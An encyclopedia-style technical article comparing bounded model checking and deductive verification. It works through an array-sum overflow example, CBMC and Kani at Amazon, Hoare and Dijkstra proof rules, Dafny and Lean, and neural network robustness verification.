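# Bounded model checking and deductive verification of software and neural networks

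## Programs, properties and what it means to verify them

Bounded model checking and deductive verification are two methods of software verification, which uses logic to establish what a program can and cannot do. Bounded model checking examines every execution of a program up to a fixed number of steps and produces a concrete failing run if one exists within that limit. Deductive verification derives a proof that the program meets its requirements on every input, however long it runs. Robert Floyd and Tony Hoare laid the foundations of deductive verification in the late 1960s, and Armin Biere and colleagues introduced bounded model checking in 1999. Researchers now apply both methods to neural networks as well as to hand-written code.

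### States, executions and specifications

A program's state consists of the point it has reached in its code, the values of its variables and the contents of its memory, which together determine what it does next. Each instruction takes the program from one state to another. An execution is the sequence of states that follows from a particular input.

*A Survey of Automated Techniques for Formal Software Verification* (D'Silva, Kroening and Weissenbacher, 2008) divides properties into safety and liveness. A safety property rules out bad states, such as dividing by zero or writing past the end of an array. A liveness property requires that something good eventually happens, such as a server answering every request. Most of what follows concerns safety. Hillel Wayne, in the newsletter Computer Things, points out that a system that can violate a safety property can do so in a finite number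 of steps. This is why it makes sense to search to a limited depth, since a deep enough search will reach any violation.

A specification is a precise statement of what a program must do. It usually consists of a precondition, which is what the code may assume when it starts, and a postcondition, which is what must be true when it finishes. *An Axiomatic Basis for Computer Programming* (Hoare, 1969) introduced the notation P {Q} R for the claim that if P is true before program Q starts, then R is true when Q finishes. Hoare's worked example divides x by y by repeatedly subtracting y, counting the subtractions in q and keeping what is left in r. The postcondition is that x = r + y × q and that r is smaller than y. Hoare can prove this without a precondition that rules out y = 0, because the loop never ends in that case and the claim covers only runs that end. Proving that a program finishes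 takes a separate argument.

A counterexample is an input, together with its execution, that breaks the property. Engineers tend to value counterexamples because they can replay one and watch the program fail. A verifier is sound if it never reports a property as proved when the property is false. D'Silva and colleagues illustrate this with a tool that looks for divisions by zero. If the tool checks only some of the values a divisor can take, finds no zero and reports that there are no division errors, the report is unsound, because a value it skipped may be zero. A tool that checks every value the divisor can take, plus some that never occur, can safely make the same report if it finds no zero, though it will sometimes warn about errors that cannot happen.

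### A program that adds up an array

One small program will serve to compare the two methods. It adds the n entries of an array into an unsigned 16-bit total:

```c
uint16_t total = 0;
for (size_t i = 0; i < n; i++) {
    total = total + a[i];
}
```

The precondition is that every entry lies between 0 and 100. The property is that the total never exceeds 65,535, the largest number that fits in 16 bits.

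Hoare listed three things a machine may do when a result is too large: fail to complete the operation, keep the largest number it can represent, or wrap around to zero and continue from there. Unsigned numbers in C wrap, so the stored total is always at most 65,535, and a check on it would pass even on runs where the sum overflowed. The property therefore has to be about the exact sum: on every pass through the loop, total + a[i], computed without wrapping, is at most 65,535.

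The first 655 entries can add up to at most 65,500, so overflow first becomes possible at the 656th entry. That entry can bring the sum to 656 × 100 = 65,600, which the program stores as 64. The precondition, as it stands, does not limit n.

### Why testing samples, and why no tool can decide everything

The obvious way to check such a program is to run it on some arrays. But there are 101^656 different arrays of length 656, a number with more than 1,300 digits, so a tester can only ever sample them, and a lot depends on how. Someone who thinks of trying 656 entries of 100 finds the overflow at once. Someone who fills arrays of that length with random entries gets sums near 32,800 and would meet an overflow about once in 10^1222 tries. (Random arrays twice as long would do much better, since there the average sum is already past the limit.)

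In *Notes on Structured Programming*, Dijkstra (1970) considered a circuit that multiplies two 27-bit integers. It has 2^54 possible inputs, and trying them all at some tens of microseconds per multiplication would have taken more than 10,000 years. Dijkstra concluded that testing can show the presence of bugs but never their absence, and that the only hope was to reason from the circuit's internal structure. "Never" is slightly too strong, because some programs, though few useful ones, have few enough inputs to test them all. In *Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level*, for example, Manino, Farias and colleagues (2025) used brute force to establish the right answers for single mathematical functions in their benchmark.

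Reasoning from structure also has a limit. In programming terms, Rice (1953), in *Classes of Recursively Enumerable Sets and Their Decision Problems*, proved that if some programs have a property and others lack it, and the property concerns what programs compute, then no algorithm can decide for every program whether it has that property. To see why failing assertions are undecidable, suppose a tool could always decide whether a program ever reaches an assertion that fails. We could add an assertion that always fails to the end of any program without assertions. The new program would fail exactly when the original finishes, so the tool could decide for every program whether it finishes. Turing proved in 1936 that no algorithm can do that.

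The theorem applies to programs with unlimited memory. A real computer has finitely many states, so in principle a tool could visit them all, but the number of states grows exponentially with the number and width of the variables, which usually makes this infeasible. The theorem rules out only a tool that always returns the right answer, unaided, for any program and any property. It still allows particular programs, including the array sum, to be verified. Møller and Schwartzbach (2024) conclude in *Static Program Analysis* that automated reasoning about software generally has to approximate.

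So every method is limited in depth, automation or generality. Bounded model checking does not examine executions longer than its bound. Deductive verification covers executions of any length, but someone has to supply parts of the proof, above all loop invariants, which are statements that stay true through every pass of a loop. Other tools cover every execution without human help, but some check only a short list of simple properties, and neural network verifiers accept only one kind of program.

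### What SAT and SMT solvers decide

Both methods usually produce a logical formula and pass it to a solver. A SAT solver takes a formula whose variables are each true or false and decides whether any choice of values makes the formula true. Albarghouthi (2021) gives two examples in *Introduction to Neural Network Verification*. The formula "(p or q) and (not p or r)" is satisfiable, for example with p and r true and q false. The formula "(p or q) and not p and not q" is unsatisfiable, because the last two parts require both variables to be false, while the first requires at least one to be true. An SMT (satisfiability modulo theories) solver decides the same question for formulas that also contain numbers, arrays or other data. For example, x = 1 and y = 0 satisfy the formula "x − y > 0 and x ≥ 0".

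To prove that a property always holds, a verification tool gives a solver a formula that describes a violation of the property. If no values satisfy the formula, none of the executions it covers violates the property. Any values that do satisfy it form a counterexample, which includes a value for every input.

SAT is NP-complete, so no known algorithm is fast on every formula. But practical solvers can handle formulas with hundreds of thousands of variables, according to Leonardo de Moura and Nikolaj Bjørner's article *Satisfiability Modulo Theories* (2011).

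The formula has to use the same arithmetic as the machine. De Moura and Bjørner show this with binary search, which looks for a key in a sorted array by repeatedly computing the midpoint of two positions, low and high. Over the ordinary integers, the midpoint always lies between the two. In 32-bit arithmetic, if both positions equal 2^30, their sum wraps around to −2^31 and the program tries to read outside the array. Finding this case requires a solver that reasons about bit-vectors (numbers of fixed width) rather than ordinary integers. Like the overflow in the array sum, this bug appears only when the array is large, here more than a billion entries long.

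### Neural networks as programs

A trained neural network is a program too, although nobody wrote out its logic. *Neural Network Verification is a Programming Language Challenge* (2025) describes networks as programs that emerge from data through training. Training adjusts a large set of numbers, the weights, which are then fixed. The trained network passes its input through a series of layers. Each unit in a layer multiplies the numbers it receives by its weights, adds up the results and a constant, and typically applies a simple non-linear function to the sum. A very common choice is ReLU, max(0, x), which replaces negative numbers with zero and leaves others unchanged. In matrix form, a ReLU layer turns an input x into max(0, Wx + b), where W holds the weights and b the constants. The whole network is a function f that applies one layer after another. Albarghouthi's smallest example is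 the network max(0, 2x + 1), which turns 1 into 3 and −3 into 0.

Written as code, such a network is a long sequence of multiplications, additions and comparisons, with no loop whose length depends on the input in a complicated way. Even a recurrent network, which applies the same layer again for each word of a sentence, repeats it a number of times determined by the input's length. The impossibility argument above depends on the question of whether a program ever finishes, which does not arise here.

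The branches make verification difficult. In a formula for an SMT solver, each ReLU becomes two conditions. If the input is above 0, the output equals the input; otherwise, the output is 0. A network with 300 ReLUs therefore has up to 2^300 combinations of cases. Manino and colleagues note that the decision problem is NP-complete for the most popular kinds of network and property.

No one can fully specify what an image classifier should do, because no one can define in a formula what makes an image show a cat. That is why people train networks for the task, and it also rules out a proof that the classifier is simply correct. People can specify narrower properties, nearly always of the form x ∈ D_in implies f(x) ∈ D_out, meaning that every input in the region D_in gives an output in the region D_out. The first part is the precondition and the second the postcondition. Albarghouthi gives the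 example of a network that advises aircraft on avoiding collisions and picks the action with the lowest score. If the other aircraft is at least 55,947 feet away and much slower, the score for doing nothing must stay below 1,500.

The property that researchers have studied most is robustness, which requires that small changes to an input leave the network's answer unchanged. Fix an input c and a small distance ε. The network is robust around c if

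‖x − c‖ ≤ ε implies argmax f(x) = argmax f(c),

where argmax picks out the class with the highest score. For a handwritten digit of 28 × 28 pixels, with brightness running from 0 to 1, one might let every pixel change by up to 0.1 and require the same digit as the answer. A counterexample is then an image that looks almost identical to the original and that the network reads as a different digit.

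High accuracy on a test set does not show that a network is robust, since even very accurate networks have turned out not to be. Robustness must hold for inputs that appear in no data set. Even with only 256 shades of grey, more than 10^1100 images lie within 0.1 of a single image of a digit. Robustness is also a local property, so a proof for one image of a seven does not cover other images of sevens.

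### What "verified" covers

Le Blanc and Lam (2024) begin *Surveying the Rust Verification Landscape* by asking what it would mean to verify Rust code. It might mean only that the code does not crash, or that it computes the right results. Even once the property is chosen, the word "verified" remains ambiguous. Le Blanc and Lam describe CBMC, a widely used tool for C, as a bounded model checker. Deductive tools, they write, require contracts and loop invariants, which can be burdensome to provide, but their guarantees have no bound. For the array sum, a bounded check of ten passes through the loop covers arrays of up to ten entries. A deductive proof, if one exists, covers every array that the precondition allows. Either tool may report success, so anyone relying on the result first needs to know which executions it covers.

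## The case for checking up to a bound

To run a bounded check on the array sum, an engineer writes down the property, picks a bound and starts the tool. The engineer doesn't have to find a loop invariant. The check uses machine arithmetic, including wraparound, and if the property fails, the tool gives the engineer a specific array that makes it fail.

Finding counterexamples has been the core of the case for checking up to a bound since 1999, when Biere, Cimatti and colleagues introduced the method in *Symbolic Model Checking without BDDs*. The paper called finding counterexamples "arguably the most important feature of model checking" and claimed that the method found them fast and found the shortest ones. Developers of later tools want more than counterexamples. Daniel Kroening, who co-developed the C checker CBMC, said in an interview with the tool's developers (Junges, 2025, *CBMC*)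 that industry values "proof that bugs are absent" more than the bugs a tool finds.

Hardly anyone disputes that bounded model checking finds bugs. It can show that a program has none only when the bound covers every execution, which is possible for some programs.

### One formula for every short run

Write s0, s1, …, sk for the states of a system at successive steps, where k is the bound. Let I(s) mean that s is a possible starting state, T(s, s′) that the system can go from s to s′ in one step, and P(s) that the property holds in s. In slightly different notation from that of Biere, Cimatti and colleagues (2003), in *Bounded Model Checking*, the formula for a safety property is

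I(s0) ∧ T(s0,s1) ∧ … ∧ T(s(k−1),sk) ∧ (¬P(s0) ∨ … ∨ ¬P(sk))

where ∧ means "and", ∨ means "or" and ¬ means "not". The term I(s0) makes the run begin where the system can really begin. Without it, the solver could start from a state that never occurs. The T terms make each state follow from the one before. The bracket at the end requires the property to fail in at least one of the states. The solver is free to choose everything else, including the inputs.

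Biere and colleagues work through an example in which two processes share a resource. A state is a pair of bits, one per process, and each bit is 1 while its process is using the resource. The system starts in 00, and the property is that it never reaches 11. In the correct design, a process can start using the resource only from 00, so the system cannot reach 11. They then add a faulty step from 10 to 11 and set k to 2. The formula now has a solution, s0 = 00, s1 = 10, s2 = 11, which is the failing run. With k = 1 the formula would have no solution, because reaching 11 takes two steps.

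So a solution is an execution that breaks the property. If there is no solution, no execution of k steps or fewer breaks it, and nothing follows about step k + 1. Users typically start with a small k and raise it, and if they go up one step at a time the first counterexample they meet is also a shortest one. (Solvers also run out of time or memory, in which case the user learns nothing.)

### From code to bits

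For software, counting individual steps is awkward, so tools count passes through loops instead. The CProver manual's *Understanding Loop Unwinding*, part of CBMC's documentation, shows how a loop becomes a nest of "if" statements, each holding one copy of the loop body. With two passes, the array sum turns into this:

```c
if (0 < n) {
    assert(total + a[0] <= 65535);
    total = total + a[0];
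    if (1 < n) {
        assert(total + a[1] <= 65535);
        total = total + a[1];
    }
}
```

The assertions compute the sum in a type wide enough not to wrap. For arrays of up to two entries, the new program does exactly what the old one did.

The next step is renaming. In a program, "total = total + a[0]" is an instruction, but read as an equation it would force a[0] to be zero. The tool therefore gives a variable a fresh name each time the program assigns to it, which compiler writers call static single assignment form:

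- total0 = 0
- total1 = total0 + a[0] if 0 < n, and otherwise total0
- total2 = total1 + a[1] if 1 < n, and otherwise total1

These equations serve as I and T. The tool adds the precondition that every entry lies between 0 and 100, and the requirement that some assertion fails: either 0 < n and total0 + a[0] > 65,535, or 1 < n and total1 + a[1] > 65,535.

A SAT solver knows nothing about numbers, so the last step before solving is to translate the equations into true/false variables. A 16-bit number becomes 16 of them. Addition becomes the circuit that a chip would use: each bit of the sum is 1 if an odd number of the two input bits and the incoming carry are 1, and the outgoing carry is 1 if at least two of them are. Every copy of the loop body needs its own adder. (An SMT solver can take fixed-width numbers directly, though it often does much the same translation internally.)

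This way of representing a program is laborious, but it catches bugs that exist only in machine arithmetic. Kroening, Schrammel and Tautschnig (2023), in *The C Bounded Model Checker*, run CBMC on a short function that returns the absolute value of a 32-bit integer. The function is correct over the ordinary integers. With overflow checks switched on, CBMC produces a formula with 221 variables, and the solver takes about four milliseconds to find the input −2,147,483,648, whose positive counterpart does not fit in 32 bits. CBMC prints the input and the value of each variable up to the failure. The user did not have to write an assertion, because CBMC can generate checks for overflow, division by zero, invalid pointers and accesses outside an array.

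The formula also covers all paths at once. A program with 20 independent "if" statements in a row has more than a million paths, but the equations for it contain only 20 choices. Another technique, pathwise symbolic execution, checks the paths one at a time. Kroening told Junges that the single formula makes a proof much more likely but uses more memory.

### The array sum at different bounds

With a bound of 10, the total can reach at most 1,000. The solver finds no violation, so the check passes. It also passes with bounds of 100 and 655.

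At 656 the formula becomes satisfiable. A solution needs an n of at least 656 and entries that fall short of 100 by no more than 64 in total. An array of all 100s works, though solvers often return less regular values. The solver searches for values that make the sum exceed 65,535, ruling out whole groups of arrays as it goes, rather than sampling arrays as a random tester does.

An engineer who stopped at a bound of 10 would have missed the bug and seen a misleading "successful" result. CBMC can therefore add an unwinding assertion, which checks after the last copy of the loop body that the loop condition is false. After ten copies, it checks that 10 < n is false. Since nothing limits n, an array of eleven entries violates the assertion, and CBMC reports that the loop can run past the bound. The CBMC training page *What is loop unwinding* tells users to always enable these assertions.

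Now suppose the precondition limits n to 655. After 655 copies of the loop body, the unwinding assertion, that 655 < n is false, passes, so no execution is left out. The overflow assertions also hold, because the total cannot exceed 65,500. If the solver finishes, the result is a proof for every array the precondition allows, and no one has to supply an invariant.

Unrolling the loop produces 655 copies of its body, with 655 adders and 655 comparisons. (In CBMC, the bound would have to be set to 656, because CBMC counts tests of the loop condition rather than passes through the body.) A person can see at a glance that 655 × 100 is below the limit, but a solver that works on bits may have to work through all 655 adders to prove it.

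### From chips to C and Rust

Bounded model checking began with hardware. Model checkers of the 1990s explored all the states a chip design could reach and stored them as binary decision diagrams, compact graphs that represent true/false functions. These tools could usually handle a few hundred state variables before running out of memory. Biere and colleagues used a SAT solver to check whether a short failing run exists, which avoided storing the reachable states. In some of their 1999 experiments, this method instantly found errors in designs for which the older method could not even build the diagram of the starting states.

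The 2003 survey "Bounded Model Checking" took a more measured view of the method. It reported that bounded model checking tended to outperform techniques based on binary decision diagrams for runs of up to about 60 to 80 clock cycles, though the diagrams still suited some problems better. Most of the relevant companies had by then adopted bounded model checking alongside their existing tools.

CBMC grew out of work that used a C program as the reference for checking a circuit. In the interview with Junges, Kroening explains that a hardware checker encodes an adder once, whereas a software checker has to encode it again for every addition in the unrolled program. Michael Tautschnig recalls that the formulas for software were orders of magnitude larger than those for hardware and that the problem seemed intractable. Other tools simplified it by treating program variables as ideal integers or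 real numbers. CBMC's developers kept the exact semantics of C, and Peter Schrammel says this worked because SAT solvers improved rapidly in the early 2000s. There were no off-the-shelf SMT solvers yet, so the developers wrote their own translations for arrays, pointers and floating-point numbers.

ESBMC, another checker for C, started as a copy of CBMC's 2008 code, and its developers have been replacing the original parts since, according to *Benchmarking Software Model Checkers on Automotive Code* (2020). It differs from CBMC mainly in being built around SMT solvers. Gadelha's *Scalable and Precise Verification based on k-induction, Symbolic Execution and Floating-Point Theory* (2019) describes work with Lucas Cordeiro and others that improved support for floating-point arithmetic and added a mode that raises the bound automatically. They also added k-induction, which can extend a bounded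 check to runs of any length.

Kani brought the method to Rust, a language whose compiler prevents most memory errors except in code that programmers mark as "unsafe". The tool translates Rust into CBMC's internal program format, so that CBMC does the unrolling and encoding (Delmas, Hassan and colleagues, *Kani*, 2026). To check code, a programmer writes something very like a unit test, except that the inputs can take any value of their type. If the check fails, Kani can turn the counterexample into an ordinary Rust test.

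### Bounded checking at Amazon Web Services

The best-documented industrial use is at Amazon Web Services (AWS). *Code-Level Model Checking in the Software Development Workflow* (Chong, Cook and colleagues, 2020) describes the checking of AWS C Common, a library of basic data structures that Amazon's encryption software and other products depend on. Over 24 weeks, one full-time verification engineer and two interns checked 171 functions in nine modules for memory errors, division by zero and arithmetic overflow, using CBMC with unwinding assertions throughout.

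For each function they wrote a harness, a short piece of code that calls the function with unconstrained inputs. The harness for a function that looks up an item in a list, for example, creates a list whose fields can hold almost anything, assumes the list is valid, and calls the function with an arbitrary position. It then asserts that the list is still valid and that, if the function reported success, the position was inside the list.

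The team found 83 problems, and the library's developers accepted fixes for all of them. Ten were integer overflows, many of which extensive testing had missed. One occurred when the library calculated the memory needed for a new list by multiplying the number of items by the size of each. On a 32-bit machine, 2^30 items of 64 bytes need 2^36 bytes, which wraps around to zero. The program would then allocate too little memory for even one item.

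The team attributed 57 of the 83 findings to null pointers, and rated 50 as low severity and only two as high. Simpler bug-finding tools might have caught some of these, but they would not have shown that the repaired functions were free of such errors.

The work was less automatic than bounded model checking is usually said to be. The harnesses and their supporting code came to about 4,900 lines, not counting comments. Someone also had to define a valid list, and the developers argued at length over whether an empty list may point to memory. Ordinary programmers could still take part because the definitions were in C, and by the end the library's own developers had added 89 contracts to their code. Productivity also rose. One newcomer checked 1,500 lines of operating-system code in a month, whereas two years earlier an expert had needed two months for 700 lines of firmware.

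Amazon reruns the checks whenever a developer proposes a change, which keeps the proof current. The median check took 88 seconds, after about six minutes of system startup. Amazon had also applied CBMC to code that is harder to test. *Model checking boot code from AWS data centers* (Cook, Khazem and colleagues, 2020) describes a proof that the first code to run on Amazon's data-centre machines is memory safe.

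In November 2025 Tautschnig, who works at Amazon, told Junges that AWS runs such checks as part of its routine build process. In July 2026 Delmas and colleagues listed Rust projects that run Kani on every code change. They include Firecracker, which runs the virtual machines behind AWS Lambda, and s2n-quic, Amazon's implementation of a network protocol. The largest is the Rust standard library, with 16,748 harnesses that take about 69 minutes in total. A program generated those harnesses, so their number is better evidence of how little computing time the checks need than of how much people have specified.

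Delmas and colleagues also count eleven bugs, across four projects, that testing or fuzzing (running a program on huge numbers of generated inputs) had missed. One is in the s2n-quic function that decides how much data fits into a packet. A fuzzer ran the function 16,777,216 times without a failure, but Kani found one in 20 seconds, at the point where the length field grows from one byte to two. In Firecracker, engineers let the system clock return any sequence of times that never runs backwards, and Kani found a rounding error that let a virtual machine exceed its data allowance by up to 0.01%. To catch that error, a test would have had to get the timing right to less than a millisecond.

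Delmas and colleagues acknowledge that most of these projects had chosen to use Kani, so they may make it look more effective than it is. Most of the six bugs in Hifitime, a time library used in aerospace, were also found only after engineers added contracts, which come from deductive verification.

### When a bounded check is a proof

Biere and colleagues, who invented bounded model checking, conceded in 2003 that it cannot prove the absence of errors "in most realistic cases". People who think a passed bounded check proves nothing can cite that concession. An array sum that passes at 655 and fails at 656 clearly illustrates the limitation.

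Unwinding assertions make the check exhaustive when every loop has a fixed limit that the tool can reach. Kroening and colleagues demonstrate this with a binary search in an array of 16 entries. Each pass at least halves the range, so the loop body runs at most five times. With CBMC's limit set to 6, the unwinding assertion passes, and so do the checks that the program never reads outside the array, so the result holds for every execution of the function. With any lower limit, the unwinding assertion fails and CBMC can print a run that needs another pass. The user does not have to know the right bound in advance or trust an estimate of it, because the tool checks whether the bound is high enough.

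I think this reply succeeds for a good deal of low-level code, which is full of loops over fixed-size buffers, headers and keys.

However, Chong and colleagues sometimes had to cap the size of a data structure in the harness so that the check would finish, and the proof then covers only structures up to that size. Similarly, the limit of 655 entries on the array sum doesn't help if another part of the program passes in 700. Amazon's team partly addressed this by copying the assumptions about valid inputs into the library as assertions, so that ordinary tests would fail if a caller broke them.

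The reply fails where the data has no natural limit. Without a cap on n, the unwinding assertion for the array sum fails at every practical bound. The Rust standard library contains a lot of such code because its functions have to work on strings and lists of any length. *Lessons Learned So Far From a Community Effort to Verify the Rust Standard Library* (Le Blanc and Lam, 2025) describes a programme in which Amazon divided part of the verification work into 27 challenges. Contributors had completed nine, six of them with Kani. Nobody had made real progress on fifteen others. Ten of those fifteen require proofs about data of unlimited size, for which Le Blanc and Lam recommend other tools.

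Servers and controllers raise the same difficulty through their running time rather than their data. Their main loop is meant to run until someone switches the machine off, so an unwinding assertion cannot hold at any bound. Kroening and colleagues say that on such loops CBMC is for "bug hunting only". It can still be good at that. In their example, a program repeatedly takes and releases a lock, and a bound of two exposes an error that a bound of one misses. Every system with finitely many states has a bound, called a completeness threshold, beyond which further searching finds no new errors, but it is often hard to compute and far too large to use.

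Even with a known, modest bound, a check may take too long, because the formula grows with every copy of the loop body. A loop of 100 passes inside another loop of 100 passes produces 10,000 copies. Delmas and colleagues tried to check Euclid's algorithm for the greatest common divisor, which Firecracker uses, on all pairs of positive 64-bit numbers. The loop makes at most 93 passes, so a bound of 94 covers every execution. But each pass computes the remainder of a 64-bit division, which takes a much larger circuit than an addition, and the check had not finished after an hour.

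## The case for proving every execution

Euclid's algorithm, which Kani could not check within an hour, has a proof that takes a few lines. Dijkstra (1975), in *Guarded commands, non-determinacy and formal derivation of programs*, used the version that subtracts the smaller of two positive numbers from the larger until they are equal. Subtraction leaves the greatest common divisor of the pair unchanged. The two equal numbers at the end therefore have the same greatest common divisor as the two at the start, and the greatest common divisor of a number and itself is that number. The argument covers positive whole numbers of every size, and nobody has to know how many passes the loop makes. (Firecracker's version takes remainders instead of differences, but much the same argument works there.)

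Hoare held that one can, in principle, deduce everything a program will do from its text. Klein, Elphinstone and colleagues (2009), who verified the seL4 operating-system kernel, went further and called complete formal verification "the only known way to guarantee that a system is free of programming errors". That is too strong for code whose loops all have small limits, where an exhaustive bounded check can rule out the same overflows and bad memory accesses. But where inputs or runs have no limit, unrolling the loops a fixed number of times cannot cover every execution. Any argument that does must use some form of induction, showing that a statement is true at the start and that every step preserves it.

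### Working backwards from the result

Hoare's rule for assignment works backwards. If a condition must be true after "x := f", the same condition with f in place of x must be true before it. For example, total ≤ 65,535 holds after "total := total + a[i]" exactly when total + a[i] ≤ 65,535 holds before it.

Dijkstra turned this into a way of calculating. For a piece of program S and a desired result R, the weakest precondition wp(S, R) is true in exactly those states from which S is certain to finish with R true. Hoare's preconditions only had to be sufficient, and they left open whether the program finishes. For programs without loops, three rules do most of the work:

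- wp(x := E, R) is R with E in place of x
- wp(S1; S2, R) = wp(S1, wp(S2, R))
- wp(if B then S1 else S2, R) = (B ⇒ wp(S1, R)) ∧ (¬B ⇒ wp(S2, R))

Here ⇒ means "implies". The third rule is a simplified form of Dijkstra's, which also allows branches whose conditions overlap.

Dijkstra's example is a program that sets m to the larger of x and y. The desired result is that m equals x or y and is at least as large as both. Putting x in place of m gives "(x = x or x = y) and x ≥ x and x ≥ y", which simplifies to x ≥ y. So "m := x" is correct exactly when x ≥ y, and by the same calculation "m := y" is correct exactly when y ≥ x. The program "if x ≥ y then m := x else m := y" therefore works for every pair of numbers. Dijkstra used the calculation to find the conditions for the two branches, instead of writing the program first and checking it afterwards.

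To verify a finished program, a tool computes the program's weakest precondition and then has to prove that the stated precondition implies it. This implication is a verification condition, a formula whose truth implies that the program is correct.

### The loop rule

Loops are harder. Dijkstra defined the weakest precondition of a loop as "there is some k for which the loop finishes within k passes with R true". For any particular k, this is an unrolling much like the ones a bounded model checker builds, but the definition covers every k, and nobody can write out infinitely many unrollings.

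Hoare's rule gets round this with a loop invariant J, which the programmer has to find. For the loop "while B do S", with precondition P and postcondition Q, there are three things to prove:

1. P ⇒ J: the invariant holds at the start.
2. J ∧ B ⇒ wp(S, J): if the invariant holds and the loop goes round again, it still holds after that pass.
3. J ∧ ¬B ⇒ Q: when the loop stops, the invariant gives the result.

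The first two formulas imply that J holds after zero passes, therefore after one, therefore after two, and so on. None of the three formulas contains the number of passes.

*A Generalized Program Verification Workflow Based on Loop Elimination and SA Form* describes how tools such as Boogie and Why3 apply the rule. The tool replaces the loop with loop-free code. That code asserts J, gives an arbitrary value to every variable the loop changes, and then assumes that J holds. If B also holds, it runs the loop body once and asserts J again. This single copy of the body represents every iteration because it starts from an arbitrary state that satisfies J.

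### Proving the array sum

Here is the array sum again, with the property as an assertion and the counter i written out:

```c
i = 0; total = 0;
while (i < n) {
    assert(total + a[i] <= 65535);
    total = total + a[i];
    i = i + 1;
}
```

The assertion is about the exact sum, as before. While it holds, the stored total and the exact sum are the same number.

After i passes the program has added i entries of at most 100 each, which suggests the invariant

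0 ≤ i ≤ n and 0 ≤ total ≤ 100·i.

The invariant holds at the start, when i and total are both 0. For the second obligation, we work backwards from the invariant through the loop body. Before "i = i + 1", the condition is 0 ≤ i + 1 ≤ n and 0 ≤ total ≤ 100·(i + 1). Before a[i] is added to total, it is 0 ≤ i + 1 ≤ n and 0 ≤ total + a[i] ≤ 100·(i + 1). The assertion also requires total + a[i] ≤ 65,535.

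All this has to follow from the invariant, the loop condition i < n and the precondition that a[i] lies between 0 and 100. Most of it does. Since i < n, i + 1 is at most n, and since total is at most 100·i and a[i] at most 100, their sum is at most 100·(i + 1). But total + a[i] can be as large as 100·(i + 1), so the assertion requires

100·(i + 1) ≤ 65,535,

and nothing limits i. The proof fails. A solver can refute the formula with i = 655, n = 656, total = 65,500 and a[655] = 100, which is the overflow at the 656th entry.

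The stuck formula also shows which assumption is missing. It holds whenever i is at most 654, and i is always less than n, so the precondition needs n ≤ 655. Then 100·(i + 1) is at most 65,500 and the proof succeeds. Hoare expected failed proofs to be useful in this way. If a program relies on an unstated feature of one machine, an attempt to prove it correct from axioms that hold on all machines will fail, and the programmer can either change the program or write the assumption down.

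When the loop stops, i equals n, so the third obligation gives total ≤ 100·n, which callers can rely on as the function's postcondition.

The proof is as long for 655 entries as for five. If total were a 64-bit number and the limit on n were a billion, the same three obligations would be enough, with larger constants. A bounded check of that program would need a billion copies of the loop body.

So far the proof only rules out overflow. A program that left total at 0 would satisfy the same invariant. To prove that the function computes the sum, the programmer adds total = a[0] + … + a[i−1] to the invariant. Each pass adds a[i] and increases i by one, which keeps the equation true, and when the loop ends the equation covers all n entries. A program is functionally correct if it computes exactly what its specification requires, and this is the main thing that advocates of deductive verification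 want to prove beyond the absence of crashes.

We must still show that the loop ends. The usual method is older than Hoare logic. In *How can we reason about software?*, Leroy (2021) traces it to a 1949 talk in which Alan Turing presented a hand proof of a program that computes factorials using only addition. Turing asked the programmer to name a quantity that keeps decreasing and reaches zero when the machine stops. Dijkstra's version requires a whole number that is never negative while the loop continues and falls by at least 1 on each pass. For the array sum, n − i works. For Euclid's algorithm, Dijkstra used x + y, which falls with every subtraction because both numbers stay positive. Turing noticed that the decreasing quantity can also be an upper limit on the running time.

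### Proving a large program in pieces

Turing compared checking a program to checking a long addition. If the sum shows only the answer, a checker has to work through all of it at one sitting, because each column depends on the carry from the one before. If it also shows the total of each column, the checker can verify the columns separately and in any order. Assertions inside a program likewise let a checker verify its parts separately.

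Contracts extend this to whole functions. Hoare wrote that once a function is proved to meet its contract, the result can serve as a lemma in the proof of any program that calls it. A programmer can also replace the function with another that meets the same contract, and the callers' proofs remain valid.

The array sum's contract rules out a call with 700 entries, which a bounded check of the function alone does not. A deductive verifier makes n ≤ 655 a proof obligation at every call. Once it has proved this, perhaps from the caller's own precondition, it can use total ≤ 100·n in the caller without analyzing the loop again. It verifies the function only once, however many callers there are.

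Some programs are harder to divide into separate parts. The seL4 kernel keeps some of its data in structures that many of its functions can reach. Klein, Andronick and colleagues, in *seL4*, give the example of the lists of threads (separate strands of execution) waiting to run. Every pointer operation in the kernel has to preserve an invariant about these lists, not only the operations in the few functions that manage them. The team made this easier by first writing the kernel in Haskell, where a function's side effects (the changes it makes to data elsewhere) are explicit, and then translating it into C by hand.

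### What the user writes

Deductive tools fall into two families, which differ in who does the proving.

In Dafny, Frama-C and Verus, the user annotates the program, and the tool derives verification conditions and sends them to an SMT solver. Rustan Leino designed Dafny as a programming language with contracts and invariants built in. The array sum looks like this:

```dafny
method Sum(a: array<int>) returns (total: int)
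  requires a.Length <= 655
  requires forall k :: 0 <= k < a.Length ==> 0 <= a[k] <= 100
{
  total := 0;
  var i := 0;
  while i < a.Length
    invariant 0 <= i <= a.Length
    invariant 0 <= total <= 100 * i
  {
    assert total + a[i] <= 65535;
    total := total + a[i];
    i := i + 1;
  }
}
```

The "requires" lines are the precondition. Dafny's int type has no upper limit, so the assertion is about the exact sum. The user writes no proof steps, and Dafny finds the decreasing quantity for this loop automatically. Without the first "requires" line, Dafny reports that it could not prove the assertion. Frama-C does this job for ordinary C, with the annotations in comments, and Verus does it for Rust. Le Blanc and Lam describe an older tool of this kind, VCC, which translates annotated C into Boogie's intermediate language and passes the resulting formulas to the solver Z3.

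In a proof assistant such as Isabelle, Rocq or Lean, the user states theorems and writes their proofs, and a small program checks every step. In Lean, the obligation that caused the trouble in the array sum could read:

```lean
theorem step (i n total x : Nat)
    (h1 : i < n) (h2 : n ≤ 655)
    (h3 : total ≤ 100 * i) (h4 : x ≤ 100) :
    total + x ≤ 65535 := by omega
```

Here x is the next entry, and "omega" is a procedure that finds proofs in simple arithmetic. For harder statements, the user guides the proof step by step. A full proof about a C program also needs a mathematical definition of what C code does. Someone has to write that definition unless they can use an existing framework such as the Verified Software Toolchain.

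A proof assistant takes more work, but the user can state and prove almost any mathematical claim, including claims about all programs in a language. The user also has to trust less code. An SMT solver is a large program, and if it wrongly reports that a formula is unsatisfiable, the verifier accepts a false proof. With Isabelle, only the component that checks the proof steps has to be correct. Klein and colleagues estimate that someone could write an independent checker in a few hundred lines of code.

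### The seL4 kernel

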